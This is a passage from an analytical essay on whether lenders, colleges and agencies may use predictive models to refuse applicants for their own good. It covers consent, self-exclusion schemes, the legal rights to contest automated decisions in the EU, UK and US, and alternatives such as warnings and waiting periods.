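Most of these objections would fail if the applicant had agreed to be refused. Lack of consent is part of Dworkin's definition of paternalism. He writes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that any sensible view must distinguish doing people good at their request from doing it against their will. A lender that refuses the woman who needs rent money could look for her agreement in the terms she accepted when she applied, or in an earlier request to be refused. Failing that, it could argue that she would have agreed if she had been calm and well informed, or that she will be glad later.

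### Ticking a box

Suppose a woman can't apply for a loan without ticking a box to let the lender use automated scoring to decide whether the loan is right for her. The model predicts that the loan will leave her worse off, and the lender refuses her.

The applicant did agree to be scored, but people who apply for loans expect the lender to check whether they will repay, and most would take the consent box to mean that. Similarly, someone who goes to a job interview accepts that the employer may turn her down, but she hasn't agreed to be rejected because it thinks she would be happier somewhere else.

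The lender could reword the consent box to say that it might refuse an applicant for her own good. She would then know about the condition, but ticking the box still wouldn't show that she wanted it. If nine other lenders offered the same loan without the condition, choosing this one would suggest that she didn't mind it. If this were the only lender in town, or if all ten had the same box, her tick would show only that she wanted a chance of a loan. Someone who has to accept such a condition to claim unemployment benefit has even less choice, because no other agency pays it.

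In a 1972 essay, also called *Paternalism*, Dworkin describes a similar problem in politics. Citizens agree to be governed by elected representatives who may sometimes restrict them for their own good. He compares this consent to a blank cheque and concludes that the representatives' power needs carefully defined limits. The terms of a loan application can be just as open-ended, and borrowers, unlike citizens, can't vote to remove the lender.

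An applicant's agreement would mean much more if she could withhold it and still get the loan. The lender could ask her separately whether it should refuse her if it predicts that the loan will leave her worse off, or tell her and let her decide. It should not preselect either answer. Russia's central bank has adopted a comparable rule for the extra services microlenders sell with their loans. According to Business Magazine's *Russian Microfinance Firms to Be Banned from Pre-Checking Consent for Additional Services* (2026), customers must express any consent personally and clearly.

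If an applicant asks for a loan only if the forecast is good, a lender that turns her down because the forecast is bad is doing what she asked. But the lender would have to explain the forecast before she agrees to that condition. She might choose differently on learning that people like her end up 7 points lower with the loan on average, give or take 8.

### Asking in advance to be turned away

Long before they apply, people sometimes ask to be refused. Dworkin imagines a man who knows that he gives in to temptation and asks a friend to refuse his later requests. In the classical example, Odysseus orders his crew to tie him to the mast and ignore any later order to free him, because he knows the Sirens' singing will make him want to go to them.

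GAMSTOP lets people in the UK exclude themselves from online gambling. According to GAMSTOP's *History*, a person gives her details online, proves her identity and chooses a minimum period of six months, one year or five years, during which she cannot cancel. According to GAMSTOP's *My exclusion has expired. How do I remove it?*, the exclusion then continues for seven more years unless she signs in and then phones to end it.

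Most people who gave feedback on GAMSTOP, the national online self-exclusion scheme for gamblers, said it had helped. *Evaluating the effectiveness of the national online self-exclusion scheme* (Clifford, Theobald and Arora, 2021) assessed it for the research firm Sonnet. GGB News' *GAMSTOP Evaluation Proves Self-Exclusion a Success* reports that, based on feedback from over 3,300 users, 82 percent had stopped or cut back on gambling and 84 percent felt safer. These people had already decided to stop, often after heavy losses, so some would probably have cut back anyway.

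Greo Evidence Insights' *Rethinking self-exclusion and its role in gambling harm reduction* points out that self-exclusion relies on people recognising that their gambling is harmful. This limits how many people self-exclusion can reach, but also makes the refusals easy to justify. Success among people who asked to be refused is weak evidence for refusing people who didn't.

*Individuals now able to impose self-bans on loans* (Bank of Russia, 2025) describes a similar scheme for loans in Russia. Since 1 March 2025, Russians have been able to use a government website to ban themselves from borrowing. They can block loans from banks, microlenders or both, and can limit the ban to online applications. Lenders must check the applicant's credit history for a ban and refuse her if they find one. A lender that lends despite a ban can't make her repay.

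*Самозапрет на кредиты установили 23,2 млн человек* (Artsyan, 2026) reports that 23.2 million people had a self-imposed credit ban in force by 1 December 2026. Few of them may have wanted protection from their own decisions, since the central bank promotes the ban mainly as a way to stop criminals taking out loans in other people's names. Finland's figures are ambiguous for the same reason. *The Positive credit register will be launched in the spring* (Finnish Tax Administration, 2024) presented a voluntary credit ban as a way to fight over-indebtedness, but *Voluntary bans on credits have nearly doubled due to recent data breaches* (Finnish Tax Administration, 2025) reported about 33,500 new bans after a data breach at the food company Valio.

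Britain's Vulnerability Registration Service is closer to what Dworkin had in mind. North Warwickshire Borough Council's *Vulnerability Registration Service (VRS)* says people can ask firms to temporarily decline them for financial services, perhaps because they don't feel able to decide in their own best interests. Joining is free, and nobody checks whether they are vulnerable. They can remove themselves when their circumstances improve, according to Resolver's *The Advocacy Spotlight* (2026), but not every lender consults the register.

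It is unclear whether registering leaves borrowers better off. *Are the most vulnerable offered fair access to credit* (2025) sets out a plan to compare vulnerable people's credit profiles before and after they register with a third party, and the researchers expect an improvement. An improvement would be hard to attribute to registration, though, because people tend to register at a low point, from which many would recover anyway.

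### When she changes her mind

Suppose that in October the woman asked every lender to refuse her for a year, because she kept borrowing to shop online. In December her employer pays her late and she needs a loan for the rent. Dworkin thinks Odysseus's crew may ignore him even if he says he has changed his mind, since that is the change he wanted to guard against. The woman, though, was guarding against an urge to shop, so a lender that uses her October request to refuse her the rent loan overrules her on a question she hadn't considered.

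The lender may not be able to tell the difference, since she could say "rent" and buy shoes. Much therefore depends on how quickly she can cancel her request. The Finnish Tax Administration's *Voluntary ban on credits* tells people that they can remove a ban at any time with immediate effect, so the ban offers little protection against an impulse. In Russia, if a credit bureau records the cancellation on Monday, the ban ends on Wednesday. Bank of Russia's *Все о самозапрете гражданина на заключение договоров кредитов (займов)* (2024) explains that the delay stops people from cancelling and immediately borrowing, makes it harder for someone else to pressure them into it, and gives them time to think.

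GAMSTOP's six-month minimum ban suits gambling better than loans, because people don't need to bet but may need to borrow to keep their homes. A two-day delay on loans would outlast many urges to shop and usually leave time to borrow for the rent. People whose urges last longer might want a longer ban. Lithuania's "Don't grant me a loan" register let people choose a ban of six months to two years, and the members of an association of small-loan companies promised not to lend to them during that time.

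The Lithuanian Chamber of Notaries, in *People unwilling to obtain quick loans*, reports that parents whose children had borrowed money were especially interested in the register, but only the borrower or a court could put someone on it. A parent can't consent for an adult child, even if the parent is right that the child should stop borrowing.

A lender also can't treat an old opinion as a request. Ben-Moshe discusses Mr. R., who is paralysed in a riding accident and asks to have his ventilator disconnected. Two years earlier, he had told his wife that he would never prefer death to life, whatever his physical condition. He was telling her what he expected to want and hadn't asked anyone to hold him to it, even if one could argue that the remark shows what he really values. Similarly, a customer who once told her bank that she would never borrow again hasn't asked it to refuse her a loan.

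### What she would have agreed to

Most applicants have never asked anyone to refuse them. In his 1972 essay, Dworkin suggests how a legislature might justify restricting people who have not consented. He argues that we all know we are sometimes ignorant or irrational, so it would be prudent to accept some limits on our freedom as "social insurance policies". He thinks rational people would accept such limits on decisions that are dangerous, far-reaching and irreversible, or that people make under extreme pressure, and might also accept them where people fail to appreciate a serious danger.

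The woman facing eviction is under pressure, but most people can recover from a month's debt. Even for suicide, Dworkin thinks rational people would agree to a waiting period but not to an absolute ban. He also wants the authorities to meet a high standard of proof, and writes that it is better for ten people to ruin themselves than for one to be unjustly deprived of liberty. If a loan would harm 60 of 100 applicants and help the other 40, refusing them all protects only 1.5 people for each person wrongly refused.

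A lender could try to predict consent directly. It might explain the risks to past customers, give them a few days to think, ask whether they would want to be refused in various situations, and train a model on the answers. Suppose 90 percent of people with the woman's features say yes. If the lender then refuses 100 such applicants, about ten of them would have said no, and the rest haven't consented either, because the lender never asked them.

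The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin (not the Dworkin quoted so far) made this objection to hypothetical agreements in general. Suppose he would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday because he didn't know its value, and on Tuesday he learns it is worth far more. The fact that he would have agreed on Monday doesn't entitle anyone to make him sell it for $100 on Wednesday.

Doctors rely on what an unconscious patient would probably want only because they can't ask the patient, whereas a lender can ask the applicant. If she doesn't know the risks, the lender can explain them, and if she is upset, it can ask again the next day. A prediction of what she would agree to if calm and informed might therefore justify a short pause. But if she still wants the loan after she has had time to think, the lender should follow her answer instead of the prediction.

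Ben-Moshe argues that it is easier to justify overruling someone if she could come to accept the decision by reasoning from her own values. The obvious way for a lender to find out whether an applicant could accept a refusal is to let her reason about it, and if she then agrees, the lender does not need to overrule her.

### Being glad afterwards

Dworkin describes a parent's restrictions as a wager that the child will later see their wisdom. He calls this "future-oriented consent". A lender could make the same wager about its applicants and cite the British survey in which 63 percent of those refused payday loans said the refusal was "for the best".

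But the refusal can produce the gratitude. Suppose the lender turns the woman down and she moves in with her sister. A year later they have become close, and she is glad she didn't borrow. If the lender had approved her, she would have kept her flat and been glad of that. She would endorse either decision in hindsight, so the lender can't use her endorsement to choose between them. In the British survey, the people who got loans were about as content as those who didn't.

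People also adapt to disappointment. Someone refused a place on a training course may decide that she never much wanted to go. That makes the refusal easier to live with, but doesn't show that the course would have been bad for her. If an agency counted her contentment as a success, its refusals would look most successful among people who had learned to expect very little.

Some refused applicants never come to agree with the decision. If 63 of 100 are later grateful and 37 still resent it, the 63 can't consent on behalf of the 37. Even a lender that could predict exactly who would be grateful would be refusing them before they had agreed. Parents have authority over young children anyway, so they may act in the hope of later gratitude, but a lender has no such authority over its customers.

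### Whose preferences count?

A small loan rarely changes what someone cares about, but a place at college might. The philosopher L. A. Paul, in *Transformative Experience* (2014), discusses choices, such as having a child, that can teach people things they couldn't have known beforehand and also change what they value. Someone making such a choice can't decide simply by asking which option she will prefer, because her preferences may depend on what she chooses.

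Suppose an applicant badly wants to study history, but a college's model predicts that she would be happier as an electrician. The figures below show how highly she rates each life now and how highly she would rate it at 35 after living it.

| | Her rating now | Her rating at 35 |
|---|---|---|
| The college admits her | 80 | 60 |
| The college refuses her and she becomes an electrician | 40 | 70 |

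If the college counts only her later view, it should refuse her. Richard Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), proposes that someone making such a choice should weight and combine the values she holds at different times. With equal weights, admission scores 70 and refusal 55. Refusal scores higher only if her present view gets less than 20 percent of the weight.

Her later self deserves some consideration, since she will have to live with the result and can't speak up now. But Pettigrew is writing about how a person should choose for herself. A college that set the weights would be deciding how much the applicant should care about the person she may become, which she was entitled to decide. She also becomes the contented electrician only if the college refuses her, so the college can't treat her later approval as permission given in advance.

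Paul suggests that people may choose a new kind of life partly to discover what it is like and who they will become. An applicant might want to go to college for that reason even if she believed the forecast. A prediction of her satisfaction at 35 would not account for that reason.

### What the system would need on file

Of these kinds of consent, only the applicant's own instruction could make an automated refusal acceptable, and only if she was free to withhold it. She might give it while applying or months before. A lender that relied on it would need a record along these lines.

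| What to record | Example |
|---|---|
| Who gave the instruction | The applicant, after proving her identity |
| What she asked for | Refuse loans over £100 if the welfare score is below zero |
| Her reason | To control her spending |
| What the lender had told her | How the score works and how often it is wrong |
| Whether she could have borrowed without agreeing | Yes |
| How long it lasts | 1 October to 31 March |
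| How she can cancel it | Online, with a two-day delay |

Existing registers already keep some of this. According to the Bank of Russia, Russian credit bureaus send people a notice with the date and time of their request and the date the ban starts. In Finland, people must say whether they want a ban because of identity theft, to control their finances or for some other reason. The reason matters because a Finnish lender can still lend to someone with a ban once she proves that she set it, according to the Finnish Tax Administration. That proof resolves a worry about identity theft but not a worry about her own spending, because it only confirms that she is the person she wanted lenders to be careful with.

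The record should also specify who may see it. Otherwise, someone who asked for help to stop borrowing could find it harder to rent a flat. Finnish credit agencies can tell others, including landlords, about a ban if the person gives permission. The Finnish Tax Administration asks for that permission again each time someone edits their ban, and it doesn't pre-fill their previous answer.

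## How can a refused applicant contest a prediction about their own future?

An applicant can object when a lender refuses her a loan for her own good. Her chance of success depends on contestability, which is her ability to learn the grounds for the decision, answer them and have the decision changed. European law now gives her several rights against automated decisions, and most of them apply whatever the lender's reason for refusing. These rights are most useful when she can point to a mistake, such as an income recorded wrongly. A prediction that she will be better off without the loan is much harder to challenge, because nobody will see how she would have fared with it.

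### Rights to a human decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions made by software alone if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions, such as when the person has explicitly consented. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that where the law permits such a decision, the person can still give their own view, contest the result and ask for a human to intervene.

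A lender might try to avoid Article 22 by buying a score from another company and having an employee follow it. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) made that harder in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. The law firm Bristows, in *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, adds that the court read Article 22 as a prohibition, so the applicant doesn't have to invoke it. SCHUFA's score predicted repayment, but the same reasoning would probably cover a company that sold predictions of whether applicants would be better off without a loan.

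Article 22 restricts how a lender decides but does not restrict paternalism. If a loan officer with real authority considers the woman's welfare score of −7 and refuses her for her own good, the lender has complied. Similarly, an Austrian court accepted the employment service's algorithm in 2025 because advisers could override it.

The EU's consumer credit directive reaches further in one respect, because it applies whenever a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data, even if a human makes the decision (Górski, *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, 2026). Under Article 18, the customer can ask the lender for a clear explanation of the assessment, give her side, and request a review of both the assessment and the decision. A lender that rejects her must tell her how to contest the decision and, where relevant, refer her to debt advice. The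 lender can still refuse her credit after the review (La Pause Info, *Crédit refusé après une analyse automatisée*, 2026).

A refusal based on a separate welfare score does not fit these rules well. If the woman passes the creditworthiness assessment but the lender refuses her because of her welfare score, she can request a review of the decision. However, her right to an explanation covers only the creditworthiness assessment, and the lender could say that the welfare score was not part of it. She might have to rely on the GDPR for an explanation of the score, and the GDPR helps her only if the software in effect made the decision.

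### Rights to an explanation

SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026) recounts a February 2025 CJEU ruling on how much a company must explain under the GDPR. An Austrian mobile operator had refused a customer a contract worth ten euros a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria found her credit standing too weak. The court held that she was entitled to know which of her data the assessment had used and how, in terms clear enough for her to challenge the decision, and that handing over the algorithm would not be enough. If a company objects that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

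The court suggested that a company could tell people how far different data would have changed the result. An applicant facing a protective refusal most needs to know what the lender would have decided if it had ignored her welfare. If the loan would have been profitable, an honest lender would tell her, "We would have approved you if we had considered only our own profit." She would then know that the lender accepted the financial risk and refused her only because it predicted she would be better off without the loan. The ruling arguably requires something like this, since companies must describe the principles they actually applied, but the court had no reason to consider a protective refusal.

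Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation of decisions that rely on "high-risk" systems. These include systems that assess creditworthiness, and Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* also lists education and access to essential services. The explanation must clearly describe the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies to decisions that have a legal or similarly significant effect and that the applicant considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. Because the test is what she considers harmful, a lender can't avoid explaining a protective refusal by arguing that it was good for her. But Article 86 doesn't give her a right to have the decision reviewed.

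The AI Act's right to an explanation applies only where no other EU law provides the same right, so Górski concludes that the credit directive replaces it for credit scoring. A separate score for the applicant's wellbeing might fall outside the directive, but it might also fall outside the AI Act's high-risk list, which covers creditworthiness and credit scores and doesn't mention wellbeing. Someone refused a benefit or a college place has a clearer claim to an explanation under the Act.

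The EU AI Act has applied in general since 2 August 2026, but in July 2026 *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed many of its rules on high-risk systems. Under the Act's *Article 113*, those for lending, education and public services now start on 2 December 2027. Article 86 was not postponed, but the rules that define which systems are high-risk were, so it is unclear how much an applicant can do with Article 86 before that date.

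The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its regulations require American lenders to give specific reasons when they refuse credit, and telling an applicant that she failed to reach a qualifying score isn't enough. A lender that refused her because a model predicted she would be better off without the loan would have to give her the real reason, but the Act doesn't entitle her to have anyone reconsider.

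The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Britain's version of Article 22. Companies may now let software make most significant decisions alone, provided they inform the person and let her make representations, get a human to intervene and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for decisions based on sensitive data, which would include a welfare score that used someone's mental-health records. A post on Oxford Law Blogs (2026) proposes that Britain also adopt a "right to reasons" for every adverse credit decision, whether a human or software made it. That would suit protective refusals well, because the applicant objects to the reason for the refusal, and a loan officer can have the same reason as a model.

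| Law | When it applies | What the applicant can demand | Does it cover a refusal based on a welfare score? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 and the right of access | Software in effect decides alone | Explanation, human intervention, a chance to contest | Yes |
| EU consumer credit directive | A creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing | Explanation of the assessment, review of the decision | Review yes, explanation doubtful |
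| EU AI Act, Article 86 | The decision relies on a high-risk system | Explanation only | Yes for benefits and college places, doubtful for loans |
| US credit law | A lender refuses credit | Specific reasons only | Yes |
| UK data law since the 2025 Act | Software decides alone | Information, human intervention, a chance to contest | Yes |

### Can an explanation reveal a mistake?

Several papers published in 2026 argue that the usual explanations do little to help people overturn a decision. Górski calls the result a "regulatory fiction", in which a company formally complies but the customer learns nothing she can use. People expect a judge to connect the facts of the case to the rules, not to report which of her neurons fired, and he thinks a lender should explain its decisions the same way.

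*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) gives a mathematical version of the complaint. It begins with counterfactual explanations, which tell an applicant what change in her data would have reversed the decision. Suppose a lender tells the woman that it would have approved her if she earned £5 more a month. Even if she is right that £5 should not change the decision, the paper proves that this conflict shows only that the model makes a mistake somewhere close to her case. The lender may be right to refuse her and wrong to approve the person who earns £5 more.

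They reach a similar result for LIME, a popular method that uses a simple weighted sum to approximate a complex model for cases similar to one applicant's. If LIME indicates that asking for a larger loan would have raised the applicant's chance of approval, the model's predictions may be inaccurate for people like her, but the decision about her could still be right. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) raises a different objection to such methods, that a person who challenges a LIME explanation is challenging an approximation of the model and not the model itself.

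Welfare scores are even harder to contest, because applicants have fewer reliable intuitions to check them against. Most people know that a higher income makes repayment more likely, but few would guess that loans help customers with low credit scores more, as the Nigerian data suggest. An applicant could easily mistake a correct pattern for an error.

A lender can also choose which explanation to give. In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) observe that many counterfactual explanations can be true of the same refusal. It may be true both that a job applicant would have got an interview with one more year's experience and that he would have got one if he were white. The first shows him how to do better next time, and the second gives him grounds to have the decision revoked. A company that wants to avoid a dispute has a reason to offer the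 first.

Giving an applicant every relevant counterfactual is difficult, because a model might reject them for a combination of features when no single feature would have led to rejection. With two features that the company shouldn't use, such as race and sex, there are three combinations to check, and with ten there are 1,023. Huang and Grote would instead let applicants put a limited number of their own questions to the model, with help from a case worker who knows what to ask. Without a limit, someone could ask enough questions to reconstruct the model or infer private data.

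Even a well-chosen explanation may be inaccurate. *Institutionalizing Explainability in Credit Scoring* (Bauer, Franke and colleagues, 2026) says that current law does not settle what counts as a sufficient explanation or how anyone could verify that it accurately reflects the model. The paper proposes an intermediary that would turn a lender's confidential model into standard disclosures for customers and supervisors.

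All of these papers rely on argument or proof, and none reports testing whether real applicants spot real mistakes. An older set of experiments, in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues, 2018), tested whether explanations make decisions seem fair, which is easier to measure. People saw fictional cases, including a refused loan, with different styles of explanation. The style mattered mainly to people who saw several styles and could compare them, but an actual applicant usually sees only one.

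### What would count as being wrong?

Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish two ways a decision can be wrong. In the stronger sense, a bank's refusal is wrong if the applicant would have repaid. In the weaker sense, it is wrong if her true features, properly analysed, put her on the approved side of the bank's cut-off. Nobody can show on the day she applies that she would repay, but a bank that lends to her eventually finds out.

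The prediction behind a protective refusal is wrong if the loan would have left the applicant better off, but no later event can settle whether it would have. If she borrows elsewhere and is miserable, she might have been more miserable without the money. If she goes without and loses her flat, the lender can still say that the debt would have been worse. She therefore could not win a review that required her to prove the prediction wrong.

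Huang and Grote distinguish evidence strong enough to trigger a review from evidence strong enough to overturn the decision. Many of the objections a refused applicant could raise against the forecast are strong enough only to trigger a review.

### Wrong records and missing facts

Wrong data is the easiest ground to prove. In an example from Huang and Grote, a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because its records overstate her debts relative to her income. A counterfactual explanation would reveal the error only if it mentioned that ratio, so Huang and Grote recommend showing her the record and asking whether it is correct. The Council of the EU's text of the credit directive partly requires this. A lender that rejects someone after consulting a credit database must tell them, free of charge, what it found, which database it used and what categories of data it took into account.

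If an applicant's payslip shows that the lender recorded her income wrongly, a reviewer can correct the record and run the model again. If the new result no longer supports the refusal, the lender can defend it only by questioning its own model. But when the model predicts how much a loan would help the applicant, a correction can also weaken her case. If she proves that her credit record is better than the lender thought, she may move into a group that the loan helps less.

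The applicant might instead produce a fact the model didn't have, which Freiesleben and colleagues call overruling evidence. The woman could show an eviction notice, and the courier a letter from an employer who will take him back once he has a working motorbike. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that an ideal model makes no more mistakes on average, and may make fewer, when it uses extra information. A lender that ignored the notice would therefore be defending a worse forecast than it could have made.

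The lender has no estimate for people with eviction notices, so the reviewer must judge without a model how much the notice matters. A sensible reviewer could see that losing a home is worse than a hard month of repayments, but a cousin's letter promising to help with the instalments would be harder to assess. The type of refusal also affects what the reviewer may consider. Eviction is a strong reason to contest a welfare score, but it is irrelevant to an affordability check.

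### Averages that may not fit

Many people dislike being judged by how others have behaved. Participants in a study by Binns and colleagues raised this objection, and also complained that automated decisions were arbitrary or undignified. Huang and Grote make the objection about being judged by others' behavior more precise with an example. A hospital's model predicts that Yaojun is at high risk of chronic fatigue because he is vegan, and vegans often lack iron. But he has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave people with too much iron. Even if the model is right about 95 percent of patients, he has a good reason to think it is wrong about him.

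Yaojun succeeds because he can name the fact that sets him apart. Suppose a loan would harm 60 of 100 similar applicants and help the other 40, and the woman says she is one of the 40. All 100 could say the same, so a reviewer who accepts her bare claim must accept everyone's, and one who rejects it will turn away the 40 people for whom it is true. If she has repaid five such loans and kept her flat each time, the reviewer has some evidence of how she copes, but no proof that borrowing left her better off.

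Some of the best evidence is available only to the lender. Companies can usually build many models that are equally accurate overall but give different predictions for particular people. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that applicants should be told when this happens, and they show how to calculate what the disagreement implies. Suppose six of ten equally good models would lead to refusal for the woman and four to approval. At least four of the models must be wrong about her, because four are wrong if her features warrant refusal and six are wrong if they warrant approval. Assuming her data are correct, a lender that picked one of these models at random therefore had at least a 40 percent chance of picking one that is wrong about her.

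Models should often disagree in this way when a welfare score is −7 with a margin of error of 8. A reviewer could act on the disagreement without deciding whether the woman would do well, because a lender that overrules someone for her own good should at least be able to say that its models agree. The woman could also ask for the margin of error, which requires no extra models.

### A measure she doesn't share

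The courier might accept every number in the forecast and still object to which outcome the lender based its decision on. Suppose the model predicts that the loan will lower his well-being score by 3 points and raise his chance of still having a job in two years from 50 to 80 percent. The lender refuses him because of the predicted drop in well-being. He cares more about having a job, and his own word is the best evidence of that.

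Most research on contestability leaves this objection out. Freiesleben and colleagues hold decision-makers to their own principles and set aside disputes about the principles themselves. Huang and Grote treat the choice of what to predict as part of whether anyone should use the model at all, and they separate that question from whether one person can have the decision about her revoked.

That division makes sense for default risk. A bank wants its money back, and an applicant can't win by saying that repayment doesn't matter to her. But in a protective refusal the lender claims to be serving the applicant's interests, so if it has measured something the applicant cares little about, the refusal fails by the lender's own standard.

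A reviewer could act on this if the lender had also predicted the outcome the applicant cares about, as in the courier's case. If the lender predicted only mood, the reviewer would have no other prediction to use, and could reasonably conclude that the lender doesn't know whether the loan is bad for the applicant by his own standards. Applicants could learn to name whichever outcome gets them approved. The courier may not value his job as much as he says, but it is hard to see how a reviewer could establish that.

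### "I don't want to be protected"

An applicant with no error to report and no new fact to offer can still contest the refusal on the ground that she understands the forecast and wants the loan anyway. This ground needs the least evidence, since the reviewer only has to confirm that she is a competent adult, knows what the lender predicts, and is speaking for herself.

Whether a reviewer can act on an applicant's challenge depends on the law. If she seems unlikely to repay, an EU directive forbids the lender to approve the loan. If she has passed the repayment check and was refused only because a model predicts she would be better off without the loan, the reviewer is free to approve it. If a statute entitles her to a benefit, she shouldn't have to argue about her welfare at all.

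The argument for letting this objection succeed by itself is that the lender admits it refused the loan only out of concern for her, and she has said she doesn't want that protection. On Parry's view of paternalism, that removes the lender's justification. Even someone who rejects Parry's view should be troubled by what follows if the objection can't succeed by itself. The woman can't show how her life would have gone, so if her informed choice doesn't count and she has no eviction notice to show, the right to contest is useless to her.

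The main argument against approving everyone who objects to a refusal is that it would protect only people who don't object, and those who object may need protection most. The Egyptian business owners who lost most from large loans may have been too optimistic, and people like that might well object. Suppose a lender refuses 100 applicants, of whom the loan would harm 60, and 50 of the 100 object. If the objectors are mostly optimists, perhaps 40 of them would be harmed, and approving them all would undo most of the protection. If they mostly know something the model doesn't, perhaps only 15 would be harmed and 35 helped. A lender could find out which case is closer by approving a random half of the objectors and tracking the outcomes of both halves.

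An applicant may also insist on a loan because a partner is pressing her to borrow, or because she is in the state she once asked lenders to protect her from. These are good reasons to check that the objection is really hers and to honour any earlier request to be refused, but they don't justify ignoring an objection that passes the check.

For a month's loan, the argument for letting the applicant's objection settle the matter seems stronger. The predicted harm is modest, most people could recover from it, and the forecast is too uncertain to override what she has said she wants. If the probable harm were grave and permanent, a reviewer might reasonably want more than her word. Even then, the burden of proof should fall on the lender, because it has the data and proposes to overrule her.

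A lender that loses on this ground might decide on review that the woman was a poor credit risk after all, and she would struggle to show that this was an excuse. That is another reason to require the lender to record, before she objects, whether it would have approved her if it had not considered her welfare.

### Who contests, and who wins

The legal scholars Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban argued in *The Right to Contest AI* (2021) that people should have an individual right to contest AI decisions, modelled on due process, alongside rules that regulate the systems in advance. They described how a law creating such a right can specify the procedure or leave it open, and can guarantee only a process or also set out what entitles a person to win. The GDPR leaves a great deal open, and Kaminski and Urban called its right to contest "barely articulated", as Freiesleben and colleagues note.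 The most important gap for protective refusals is that the GDPR doesn't specify whether rejecting the protection is enough for an applicant to win.

Good figures on how often people contest automated credit decisions, and how often they succeed, are hard to find. American health insurance offers a rough comparison. KFF, a health-policy research organisation, found that people with plans from the federal marketplace appealed fewer than 1 percent of denied claims in 2023, and that insurers upheld 56 percent of the denials that were appealed. Fewer than 44 of every 10,000 denials were therefore reversed on appeal. People with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, so the success rate is a poor guide to how everyone else would fare. Refused borrowers may also be less likely to appeal than patients, because a patient has a bill to dispute, while a borrower who needs rent this week may turn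 to family instead.

In *Understanding Contestability on the Margins* (2024), Naveena Karusala and colleagues studied how people with few resources contest decisions, by examining how they pursued land ownership claims in rural India and affordable housing in American cities. People faced serious barriers to getting information and using their rights, and relied on help from charity workers, lawyers and other intermediaries. The study covered public services in general and did not test any particular algorithm, but the same people would face the same barriers after an automated refusal. Karusala and colleagues conclude that agencies using algorithms should take on more of the work of preventing denials and helping people contest them.

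## What can a system do instead of refusing?

Instead of refusing a loan, a lender can warn the applicant about it, make her wait for it, lend her less, make the loan safer, or show her its forecast and let her decide. If the lender is wrong about her, any of these usually harms her less than a refusal would. These alternatives matter a great deal because few applicants appeal and a protective refusal is hard to overturn.

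### Warn her, then lend

In 2008 and 2009, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Adair Morse tested warnings at 77 shops of an American payday lender. According to J-PAL's *Information Disclosure, Cognitive Biases, and Payday Borrowing in the United States*, the 1,441 participants got their loans as usual, in an envelope of cash, and three-quarters of them got an envelope with one of three messages on it. One message showed the loan's annual interest rate next to typical rates for mortgages and credit cards. Another showed how payday borrowers typically repay. The third compared the dollar cost of owing $300 for three months: about $15 on a credit card and $270 in payday fees.

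The dollar figures reduced borrowing the most. Over the next four months, people who saw them were 5.9 percentage points less likely to borrow in a given pay cycle, a fall of 11 percent, and they borrowed $55 less per cycle. The other two messages cut borrowing by $38 and $28 per cycle.

So eight of every nine people who would have borrowed again still did. They may have ignored the warning, or understood it and thought the loan was worth the price. The experiment measured borrowing, not well-being, so it can't show whether the ninth person was better off. People already had the cash from the first loan when they read the message, so the experiment also can't show how many would have turned that loan down.

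Bertrand and Morse (2017), in *Information Disclosure, Cognitive Biases and Payday Borrowing*, point out that better disclosure costs little, but take no position on whether it is enough. A blog post, Credit Slips' *Disclosure 2.5* (2013), objects that the result assumes the lender's behaviour stays the same. A lender that started losing repeat business might tell its staff to play down the warning. The legal scholar Sunstein notes in *Paternalism and Behavioral Economics* that people who favour coercion, such as Conly, think many gentle measures do little or no good. An effect on only one borrower in nine gives them some support, though it is a good result for the cost of a printed envelope.

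### Make her wait

*Paternalism and Deliberation* (2025) distinguishes waiting periods, which delay acting on a decision, from cooling-off laws, which let people undo a contract. The EU's consumer credit directive includes a cooling-off right that gives borrowers 14 days to withdraw from a loan without giving a reason. They must then repay the money with interest, so the right is of little use to a borrower who has already used the loan to pay her landlord.

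A system can impose a waiting period before the applicant can spend the money. *Too Fast, Too Furious?*, by Burlando, Kuhn and Prina, studied an unplanned wait at a Mexican lender. The lender advertised loans "in minutes" but sent approved loans to its bank in batches, two to four times a day. Applicants who just missed a batch waited about ten hours longer than those who just caught it, and neither group knew about the batches. Across 11,512 loans of roughly $75 to $150, the extra wait raised the repayment rate by 5.6 percentage points. About 27 percent of borrowers defaulted overall, so the wait prevented roughly a fifth of defaults.

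In the published version, *Too fast, too furious?*, the explanation that best fits the data is that people who had to wait used the money in ways that made repayment easier. Someone who wanted to bet on tonight's match might spend the money on groceries tomorrow instead.

The study measured repayment, which is only part of how a loan affects someone's life. Customers also didn't expect the wait, and if a lender announced one, some would go to a faster lender. A tenant would rarely lose her flat because of a ten-hour delay, but she might if the delay lasted a week.

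A system can also impose a delay between loans. J-PAL's *Understanding Borrowers' Decisions* summarises a study of 1,205 payday borrowers in Indiana by Hunt Allcott and colleagues, who used survey answers to simulate several lending rules. A 30-day break after three loans in a row appeared to benefit borrowers, while a ban on payday loans could harm them. Many borrowers might welcome the break, since 54 percent said they would "very much" like extra motivation to avoid payday loans in future.

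### Lend her less

In Egypt, smaller loans spared some business owners heavy losses. But J-PAL reports that the Indiana simulations suggest tighter caps on the size of payday loans could leave borrowers worse off. The purpose of the loan may explain the difference. A shopkeeper can use a smaller loan to buy less stock, but a tenant who can borrow only half the rent still faces eviction and now owes the lender as well.

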